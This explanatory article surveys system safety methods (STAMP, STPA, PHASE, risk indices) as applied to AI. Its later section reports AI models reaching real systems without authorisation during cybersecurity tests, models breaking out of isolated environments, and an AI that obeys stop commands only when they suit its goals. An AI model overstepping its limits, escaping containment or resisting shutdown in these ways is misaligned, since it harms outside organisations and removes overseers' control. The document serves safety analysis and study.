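# System safety engineering for AI: Leveson's STAMP and STPA, hazard analysis and safety cases

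## Leveson's account of accidents, and Dobbe's seven lessons for AI

System safety engineering aims to keep complex systems from killing people, wrecking property or doing other serious harm. Its practitioners study the whole system, including the machines, software and operators, as well as the managers and regulators who set the conditions in which everyone else works. They try to find dangerous behaviour on paper, before the system runs. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of the field's pioneers. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour. Engineers apply the model through a hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is now common in aviation, defence and the car industry. In the early 2020s AI researchers began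 to use both, reasoning that a machine-learning model is one more piece of software inside a larger arrangement of people and organisations.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson starts from the claim that a system can have reliable components without being safe, and can be safe without having reliable components. A component is reliable when it consistently does what its specification requires, while a system is safe when it does not cause losses that people find unacceptable. Reliability and safety often go together, and older safety engineering treated them as nearly the same thing, assuming that preventing component failures would prevent accidents.

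One of her examples, from the STPA handbook she wrote with her MIT colleague John Thomas (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The lander used descent engines to slow its fall, and its software had to cut those engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. The sensors also gave off a false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers expected this signal, but the software requirements didn't mention it. Leveson suggests this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, but the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

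Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that the legs deployed as planned, the vibration stayed within the design specification, and the computer shut down the engines as its specification required. The lander still hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. This account is a reconstruction, which Adrian Colyer calls the "best guess" in his summary of Leveson's 2004 paper *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*. But the requirements had a gap whether or not it caused the crash, and better parts would not have closed it, because a more reliable sensor would still have sent the same false signal.

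### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it arises from the way a system's parts interact, so nobody can find it by inspecting one part. To keep a system safe, its designers and operators have to enforce limits on how the parts behave together, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a reactor must never pass a certain value. In STAMP, a loss occurs when the system's controls do not enforce its safety constraints.

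Enforcement works through a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a team, an organisation or a program, issues control actions to the process below it and receives feedback. It uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the process's current state, and chooses its next control action based on that model. Trouble often starts when the model doesn't match reality. In Thomas's mapping of the lander, the controller was the engine software and the feedback was a touchdown signal. The software disabled the engines because its process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground, where that command would have been correct.

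Control loops sit on top of one another, up through management to government. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson analyzes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where no safety device broke before the reactor gave way. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance, and heating it set off a reaction between the catalyst and a chemical called ethylbenzene. Gas built up. A protection device then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare system, as designed, and this trapped the gas. The operators thought the pressure swings were normal and added heat. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the two substances could not react. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. Government inspectors mostly checked that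 the company had the right documents.

According to the 2026 paper, Leveson currently measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas the usual practice is to combine the probability of a failure with its severity. She wants engineers to design safety in from the first concept because she thinks assurance after the fact is infeasible for systems with millions of lines of software. This is also one reason she criticizes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

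The older methods focus on failures. In FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), the analyst lists the components, works out how each could fail and scores the results. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Leveson accepts that this approach suits electromechanical parts, whose failures follow measurable rates. Software does not wear out. It follows its developers' instructions, and the harm comes from those instructions. An FMEA of the lander would have covered a failed sensor but would have had no obvious place for a working one. STAMP includes component failures as one kind of cause among several.

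### The four steps of STPA

An STPA analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. These are usually death and injury, but may include the loss of a mission, money or private information. The analysts derive hazards from these losses. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions that ...", will end in a loss. The definition separates what designers can control from what they can't. The engineers of a nuclear plant don't choose the wind direction or the site of the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as that the plant must not release radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out component faults such as "brake failure", because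 these are causes, and naming causes this early narrows the search.

Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. The diagram shows functional relationships, so air traffic control appears above the flight crew even though no cable connects them. An arrow does not guarantee that a command will be obeyed. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller that can act but receives no feedback to guide its actions.

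The analysts then look for the contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe control action and say this list is provably complete. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The brake does not engage after landing, although the crew has armed it |
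| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe | The brake engages during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The brake engages too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Context matters in every row because an action such as braking is dangerous only in some situations. An existing safeguard is not a reason to remove an entry, because the safeguard may fail.

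The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could occur. Analysts look for reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe control action, such as a faulty process model or missing feedback, and reasons why a good command might have no effect. The handbook describes a real accident that involved both. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the system would not deploy the thrust reversers. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop faster. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

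Analysts use scenarios like this to write requirements, test cases and operating procedures, each traceable to a loss. STPA does not estimate how likely the scenarios are. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and decline to argue about which case is likelier. Engineers therefore do not have to invent failure rates for software, but a manager with a fixed budget has to rank the findings by other means, such as the importance of the loss.

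### How good is the evidence?

Google offers the clearest example of STPA applied to pure software. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, described their adoption of STAMP in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. Google reports increasing success at using this "paper and pencil method" to find problems before they cause an outage. According to *STPA for Software Workshop*, by Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, Google engineer Ruben Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and its companion method for past accidents to dozens of critical internal systems. Google evidently finds the method worth its engineers' time, but these reports come from the people who run the programme, and their accounts don't establish how many outages it has prevented.

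The evidence from aviation is closer to a study. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 specialists took part, from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA. They first drew up the questions an evaluation should answer, then learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. They learned what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after their analysis. They found real flaws that professional teams using the standard methods had missed. On every question in the closing survey, more than two thirds of respondents agreed, and all respondents said that STPA gave them a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about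 human behaviour and automation. The paper also reports similar survey results from about 70 FAA staff who had attended three earlier classes.

Much of this is opinion, gathered from people who had just taken a course. The lead author also has a stake in the method, since Thomas (2026), in *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA*, lists himself as a co-developer. Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. Both men acknowledge that they did not design the exercise to test STPA on a full certification project, and that the participants did not speak for their agencies. The aviation industry has been somewhat cautious. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, presents AIR6913, a document under which companies use STPA to supplement the standard processes for civil aircraft rather than replace them.

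Direct comparisons would be stronger evidence. In the 2018 handbook, Leveson wrote that in every comparison STPA had found all the causes that the traditional methods found, and many more. In 2026 she is more guarded about comparisons with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the chemical industry's usual method, in which a team searches for deviations from intended operation. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, including STPA teams with little experience. She rates most highly a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had produced 436 actions before the plant opened but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing of the fire, found the causes and the remedies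 in less than half the time.

The result is impressive, but the study's design favours STPA. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead. The aviation evaluation has the same bias, since its test cases also contained flaws that the standard process had overlooked. Such studies can show that STPA catches some things other methods miss. Measuring how often other methods catch what STPA misses would require choosing systems without knowing their history. Neither study measured whether accidents became rarer, and identifying more scenarios does not by itself make a system safer.

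Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator and that success is limited without one. This is sensible advice, and most methods need competent users, but it also lets defenders of STPA attribute any disappointing result to a lack of skill.

### Dobbe's translation to AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology set out to bring this body of work to people who build and regulate AI. The paper takes seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* and draws a consequence for AI from each. Dobbe later published case studies of the approach with the researchers Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon.

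In four of the lessons, Dobbe warns against looking for safety in a system's individual parts. Reliable components and reliable software do not guarantee safety, a chain of events leaves out too much to describe an accident adequately, and probability is often the wrong way to express risk. He criticises technical work on AI safety for focusing mostly on the model's data, parameters and objective function. In predictive policing, for example, engineers can adjust a crime-prediction model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. If officers then use it within biased police practices, they will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become data for the next model. An analyst who draws the system's boundary around the model alone will miss this.

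The lesson on software bears most directly on today's AI. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe applies this to large language models, which he calls "unsafe by design" because they are so complex and flexible and because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. His argument doesn't fully support that phrase, but the difficulty of setting requirements is real. Engineers can list what an aircraft brake must never do, but such a list is far harder to write for a program that will attempt almost any written task.

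Instead of a purely statistical view, Dobbe offers four conditions that a controller must meet. Thomas uses the same four in his slides and credits them to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have goals, including the safety constraints it has to enforce (the goal condition). It must be able to affect the state of the system (the action condition) and to determine that state (the observability condition). It must also have a model of the process it controls (the model condition). Dobbe calls the whole scheme a "process model", but Leveson uses the term only for the controller's model of the process, which is clearer.

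Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch welfare state. The government had developed System Risk Indication (SyRI), a legal instrument that used statistical risk profiles to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled it unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the legislation gave no information about which facts could justify treating a person as a higher risk. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe moves from SyRI to the scandal without saying that the two involved the same system, so it is safer to treat them as separate.

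On Dobbe's analysis, the system met the action condition, because its risk scores informed decisions about households, but it failed the other three. The inputs were illegitimate, with algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income, so the controller could not properly observe what it was judging. It had no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and its goals included no safeguard against making one. Dobbe argues that if the designers had modelled the effect of errors on families' finances and health, they could have written a constraint that ruled out unjustified condemnation, with a proper route of appeal for anyone who disputed the verdict.

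He adds that the designers would "naturally" have identified such hazards once they had included the human side in the model, but this is easier to see in hindsight. STPA starts from the losses that stakeholders name, and a ministry that counted only undetected fraud as a loss could have drawn a clear control structure and still missed the harm to families. Including someone who feared a false accusation among the stakeholders would have made the difference.

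Another lesson is that systems drift toward higher risk over time, particularly under pressure to cut costs, and that this drift is predictable enough to manage. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, so that people notice when the assumptions behind the original design are no longer true. The forgotten catalyst at Moerdijk is the kind of change he means.

The two remaining lessons are that operator error is a product of the operator's environment and that blame is the enemy of safety. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified her role as the probable cause, but it also named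 three contributing failings by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of the vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

In Leveson's terms, the driver was a controller whom the company had set up to fail. She had to watch a system that rarely needed her, and nobody made sure she was watching. The usual response is stricter rules for drivers, which Dobbe notes can make matters worse. He prefers three of Leveson's design principles: give operators more than one path to a safe state, let them act in increments with time and feedback to correct themselves, and make reversible errors visible before they do harm. It is hard to say how far any of these would have helped in Tempe, since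 a driver looking at her phone gets little from better feedback about the road ahead. The NTSB's second and third points, about oversight and complacency, are closer to what went wrong.

Dobbe writes that it would be "naive" to think AI developers can apply these strategies straightforwardly, because AI systems' flexibility and the ways they fail make it hard to formulate process models and control structures for them at all. He also warns that people can use system safety methods irresponsibly, like any other methods, and that whoever draws the formal model also decides who holds power in it. He thinks the methods may be most useful earlier, in helping people decide whether an AI system is a good idea to begin with.

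## STPA applied to machine-learning systems and to the companies that build them

Dobbe doubted that AI developers would find it straightforward to draw control structures for their systems. He later helped test this in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning. The three researchers used this work to develop PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people who build such systems. They have since revised the paper.

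### Three case studies

The first system is an early warning tool under development at a Dutch hospital. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in preterm infants before a doctor suspects it. During the study, the tool ran in the background and doctors did not act on its predictions. The second is a Canadian research project on the artificial pancreas, a device that injects insulin automatically. The researchers want a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, to set each patient's doses without a person approving them. The third is a text-to-image generator that a filmmaker might use to draw storyboards for a client.

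Rismani led all three analyses, but her sources differed. For the sepsis tool, she met the developer and a data scientist and otherwise relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin system, she met regularly over eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom was developing dosing algorithms. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on both developers and artists. Rismani and colleagues list patients and parents as stakeholders in the medical systems but describe no interviews with them, so the losses in those two cases are what developers and analysts thought families would mind.

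They drew three boundaries for each system, which gave nine control diagrams. None of the boundaries encloses only a model. For the sepsis tool, one boundary covers data collection, another covers model development, and the third covers the tool's use on the ward.

### The insulin system, step by step

The supplement to the paper analyses the artificial pancreas in operation. The analysts listed ten kinds of stakeholder, from the patient to the provincial government that might subsidise the device, and identified four losses: death or injury, reduced quality of life, lost efficiency and lost money. They named two hazards. The device could give the patient more insulin than needed at a given time, which can push blood sugar dangerously low, or less than needed, which leaves it too high.

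The control diagram has four parts. The agent sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and a glucose monitor sends readings back to the agent. In this diagram, the patient controls nothing and has no direct channel to the agent or the pump, so a patient who feels their blood sugar falling can't tell the device to stop.

The analysts also classed the glucose monitor as a controller and its monitoring as a control action. Leveson and Thomas would more naturally treat its readings as feedback. The choice has little effect on the analysis, but it shows how two competent people could draw the same four parts differently. Rismani and colleagues accept that the analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and they suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They did not test this. One person led every case and the others reviewed her work, so nobody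 knows how closely a second team would have agreed.

They found 17 unsafe control actions for the working device but published only examples. The table sorts some of these into STPA's four types. The sorting, the hazard column and the whole last row are illustrations that do not come from the paper.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The pump fails to deliver insulin | Dose too small |
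| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe | The agent sets too large a dose | Dose too large |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent delays delivery | Dose too small when the patient needs it |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Illustration: the pump keeps delivering after blood sugar has fallen to a safe level | Dose too large |

For the last step the analysts wrote seven loss scenarios. Three concern the glucose monitor, which may be broken, give wrong readings or take them at the wrong frequency. Two concern the pump, which may have physical damage or be out of tune with the agent's commands. In the remaining two, the developers have designed or trained the algorithm badly, or have given it the wrong reward. The analysts stopped there, but an engineer could go on to write a requirement such as a ceiling on the dose, set by a physician,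 that the pump enforces whatever the agent commands. (This too is an illustration.)

Most of these scenarios involve broken or badly adjusted parts, which a competent FMEA would have found. The diagram of the algorithm's design reveals more. The researchers want personalised dosing partly because clinical trials often leave out people with other illnesses or from minority groups, so standard doses suit these patients less well. One loss scenario is that the simulated patients used to train the agent leave out the same people. The agent could then perform well in simulation but give its worst doses to the patients it was supposed to help.

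### A hazard outside the model

An auditor might test the sepsis model alone and find its accuracy acceptable, but an infant can still die because of how the tool and the doctor work together. For example, the tool might miss a case, and a doctor who has come to treat no alarm as a sign of low risk might order the blood test late. An audit of the model can measure how often it misses cases, but not how doctors respond. False alarms also cause harm. They lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which have side effects in infants, and frequent false alarms teach doctors to ignore the tool. Rismani and colleagues trace the hazard of misdiagnosis to the doctor's process model, which includes beliefs about what the tool can do.

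They also found a hazard in the data. Some entries in a hospital record exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those entries could score well on old records but fail at its purpose, which is to warn of sepsis before anyone suspects it.

Both examples are persuasive, but they rest on reasoning. The researchers did not compare the findings of an audit team and an STPA team working on the same tool.

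### What PHASE changes

Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps of STPA and changed how analysts interpret them. They widened the range of losses to include poor performance and social harms. The six losses in the storyboarding case include loss of creativity, diversity and reputation, and none is death or injury. Leveson and Thomas already allowed stakeholders to name any loss, so the contribution here is guidance, in particular the advice to consult published lists of the harms that algorithms cause.

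The second and more important change is that in PHASE the same component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, they sit above the tool in the diagram and its alarms are feedback, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the tool sits above them and its alarms are control actions. The software is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to know the hospital's policy before drawing the diagram.

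PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change after the analysis, because developers retrain it or people find new uses for it, and the safeguards lag behind. This problem also occurs outside AI, although PHASE calls it unique to AI. The catalyst at Moerdijk, for example, changed after its safety test. The problem is probably worse for AI, though, because new versions arrive quickly and their developers can't fully predict what they will do.

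STPA remains awkward to apply to general-purpose systems. The researchers found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for analyzing an image generator, because nobody could tell which hazards someone inside that boundary could control. They narrowed it to one filmmaker making one video for a client. This made the analysis possible, but it covers only one of the product's many uses.

### Time and engineering culture

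A common complaint about STPA is that it takes too long for an industry that ships software continuously. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying the method to one of the three boundaries in the image-generator case. At that rate, all three would take about a working week, which is modest for a commercial product. But that estimate excludes the interviews and the workshop, and analysts using PHASE are also supposed to update their work when the control structure changes.

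The best evidence on how companies might react to STPA is now dated, because it comes from interviews held between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports these interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their jobs. Participants liked STPA's structure and the fact that it began with harm to people. They were much less sure that their employers would adopt it. One product manager said such methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Others said that product teams were rewarded for launching products, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they put time into it.

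The participants were giving first impressions. The interviewer introduced STPA in about five minutes, using a surgical technique as the example, and then discussed it with them for ten, so the interviews don't show how long the method takes trained analysts. They do suggest what would take time. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of their entire system, and STPA can't begin without one. Several participants also wondered how the method would work for a large language model with no defined application, a difficulty the storyboarding case later ran into.

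### A frontier developer as the system

Teams carry out some of the unsafe control actions in the image-generator case. For instance, a responsible-AI team with a backlog of reviews sends its filtering requirements late, and the product team goes ahead with old settings. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) treat the whole company as the system. They modelled a generic frontier developer whose engineers write code using an AI agent that has access to the company's codebase. Their sources were public: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' risk reports, and laws in California and the European Union.

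Their governance findings come from STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA that looks for gaps in a description of how a system is meant to run. They combined the public documents into one such description and checked whether each control action had a controller, a process and feedback. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
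- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so an outsider might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have undisclosed internal owners. The study therefore found gaps in the public record but can't show that they exist in practice.

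The researchers also found that the documents name someone with authority to expand deployment but nobody with matching authority to contract it. An executive-level safety officer, for example, can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. However, the paper's own table of controls also has the officer making decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, which weakens the finding. A narrower claim is better supported: no named person can pull back a model already in use when confidence in it drops. That is still a serious omission, because a company would need this power in an emergency.

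The STPA itself uses a simpler diagram, with a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent as controllers. One unsafe control action in the analysis is that the safety team orders a shutdown too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. The order is correct, but it may come late because the team recognises the problem and has to wait for the organisation's decision procedure, or because the information reaches the team slowly. The company would have to decide in advance who may stop the agent without asking, since a more reliable off switch would not help in either case.

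The six losses in this analysis are all losses to the developer, including its intellectual property, its reputation and its control over its own codebase. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately excluded loss of life because, they argue, such losses belong to society, a stakeholder at a higher level, and mixing levels would blur the boundary. This keeps the diagram manageable, but it means that harm to outsiders appears in the analysis only as damage to the company. The Dutch ministry in Dobbe's work had the same problem.

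Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their hazards, because they lack data on how often things go wrong and think that invented numbers would give a false impression of precision. This is honest, but it leaves a safety team with eight hazards and no order for tackling them. Ranking the hazards by the importance of the loss barely helps, because seven of the eight can lead to loss of human control, and in the insulin case both hazards lead to all four losses. They leave the ranking to developers who have incident histories and operational data. Outsiders would need the same data to check that ranking, and the paper proposes that companies publish summary figures and show the full records to an auditor in confidence.

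The researchers acknowledge that this work also involves analyst judgement at every stage. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and a separate instance to group them into roughly 30 types, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Using language models this way could make STPA faster, but someone still has to check the output.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer a different aid for the last step, a table that links features of AI to the ways a control loop can fail. One example is a system that obeys a stop command only when obeying does not interfere with its own goals. Analysts can use the entries as prompts. The table covers one simple control loop during operation, and they leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable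 than people.

### The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

Real incidents are a harder test of the approach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

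Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not blame only the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, had named a failure of operational security alongside two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

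A STAMP analysis would begin with the control loops. The one sketched here is illustrative. It is based on Anthropic's public account, and neither Anthropic nor an outside investigator made it. The safety constraint is that a model without safeguards must not be able to reach real systems. Anthropic ran the models and the partner built the environment, so an analyst would ask which of them had to confirm that the environment was sealed, and what feedback would have shown them that it was not. The feedback was evidently slow, because one incident took place in January and Anthropic identified it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator it had engaged to investigate.

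The Claude models were also controllers, and their process model was wrong because people had given them a false description of the test. The Mars lander's software had a wrong process model too, but the Claude models had evidence against what they had been told and explained it away. In STPA, a controller that fails to update its process model despite good feedback is an ordinary loss scenario, so Anthropic's diagnosis fits in the control diagram as a flaw in one controller. But the diagram doesn't help explain why the models reasoned as they did or show how to train them to reason better.

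Leveson's warning about blame also applies here. Like the press's focus on Uber's test driver, calling the model misaligned could draw attention away from the people who arranged the test. But unlike Uber, Anthropic built the operator (the model), so a finding about the model's behaviour is also a finding about the company's design work, and the company can act on it.

A separate incident shows why both readings are necessary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. This time the plan itself was unsafe, so checking the network settings against it would have found nothing wrong. An analyst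 using a worst-case method such as STPA would have rejected the plan whether the model misbehaved in nine runs or in one. But explaining why the model stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs requires studying the model.

The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. An STPA would recommend that kind of constraint, but closing the connection may not be enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed, nine days earlier, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An analyst who draws a capable model as the controlled process has to assume that, unlike a reactor, it might look for gaps in its containment, and should treat every barrier in the diagram as something the model can act on.

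## The 2022 hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had tried safety engineering on a language model years before these incidents, using a more traditional method than STPA. The model was Codex, which turned plain English instructions into computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Mark Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, included a short account of its hazards. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) set out the full method. Heidy Khlaaf and Pamela Mishkin were its primary authors, with Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage, all at OpenAI. They analysed the Codex API, through which outside users sent requests to the model and received code.

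### Testing the model first

Engineers who analyse the hazards of an aircraft brake already know what a brake does and how brakes usually fail. In 2022 nobody knew this about large language models, so Khlaaf and colleagues measured what Codex could do before they asked what harm it might cause. They concede that this order may seem counter-intuitive.

Khlaaf and colleagues graded the difficulty of the request given to a code generator, whereas earlier tests mostly graded the code it produced, for example by counting the possible paths through a program. Requests range from low-level specifications, which describe one function in detail, to high-level ones, which state what a whole system is for and leave the design to the programmer. They also differ in the reasoning they require, such as tracking variables that depend on one another or coordinating processes that run at the same time.

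Codex gave encouraging results with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, even when the specification was short. It never produced a correct solution to a problem that required processes to share resources fairly or stay synchronised. It worked best on a single function or module and struggled when a request needed several modules and a design to connect them. It could not handle the requirements for an aircraft. It did better on common exercises than on unusual ones, and whether its code was correct often depended on a single word in the prompt.

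The paper describes these results in words, without pass rates, and a human expert had to interpret the outputs. The results show roughly where Codex stopped being useful, but they are a weak baseline for later models because another team would have trouble measuring how much had changed.

### From a hazard to a decision

The team then looked for hazards in six areas: the model's applications, its alignment (whether it does what the user intends), its design and implementation, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The findings include lost programming jobs, possible breaches of export control, and programmers who trust the model so much that they stop checking its code, which the paper calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

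Each hazard leads to one or more of four losses: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalisation; discriminatory harm; and "consequential error", meaning that the API leads people or institutions into mistakes that make someone's life worse. The analysts gave each hazard a severity category of 1 (catastrophic), 2 (critical), 3 (major) or 4 (minor), and a probability level of A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) or E (improbable). The number and letter together form the Hazard Risk Index, which determines who may accept the risk.

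| Decision | Index values |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The probability levels come from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The paper uses new severity categories because the standard definitions did not cover harms such as discrimination. These categories are flawed because they class "direct harm" as catastrophic, and the paper's definition of direct harm includes abusive text that causes someone to suffer. Read literally, this gives a single abusive output the same severity as a death.

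The probabilities are also less precise than their letter codes make them look. Engineers usually multiply a measured probability by a severity, but Khlaaf and colleagues had little data for measuring probabilities, so they chose the letters by judgement, using what they had learned from testing the model.

### Three hazards worked through

The paper prints three sample rows from its assessment, each with a rating before and after controls.

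| Hazard | Before | Main controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex writes code that encodes bias, such as a program that assumes only two genders | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
| Codex continues a programmer's buggy code with more bugs | 2B | Code-checking tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C |
| Codex helps someone build a weapon or another safety-critical system | 1E | Rate limits, limits on generating helper functions | 3E |

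For biased code and buggy code, the controls lower the probability by one level, from probable to occasional, which changes the risk index from 2B to 2C. OpenAI would have to stop operations at 2B, but upper management may accept the risk at 2C. Whether OpenAI can sell the product therefore depends on that one-level reduction, and according to the paper, how far each control reduces the index is "still an open question". The 2C ratings are expectations that still needed checking, and the table lists red teaming (probing the model for harmful outputs) as one way to check them.

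The weapons hazard's severity falls from catastrophic to major, while its probability stays at E. The decision doesn't change, because 1E and 3E are in the same band. The paper doesn't explain the drop in severity. A rate limit might make a weapons program slower or less likely to succeed, but it is hard to see why it would make the finished weapon less deadly. The probability was already at the lowest level, so only the severity could fall.

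Beyond these rows, the paper lists many controls that a developer could adopt quickly. An interface could highlight generated code and pause between suggestions so that programmers review them. It could also wait until the user's meaning is clearer, completing "fem" to "female" but not "f". Longer-term proposals include paying outsiders to find bias and filtering the training data to remove code libraries that help people make deepfakes. The paper does not rank the controls. It advises developers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, weighing the safety gained against the cost.

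### The reason for the "improbable" rating

The table rates the weapons hazard 1E because Codex could handle only narrow tasks or tightly specified, constrained problems. "A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" warns that the risk might grow as the model advances. Under the paper's risk bands, a rise in probability from E to D would make the hazard 1D, which is undesirable and needs a decision from upper management. A rise to C would make it 1C, and operations would have to stop.

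The unexplained drop in severity, which made no practical difference in 2022, could then keep a product on sale a few years later. With the same controls, 1D would become 3D, which is acceptable with management review, and 1C would become 3C, which upper management could accept.

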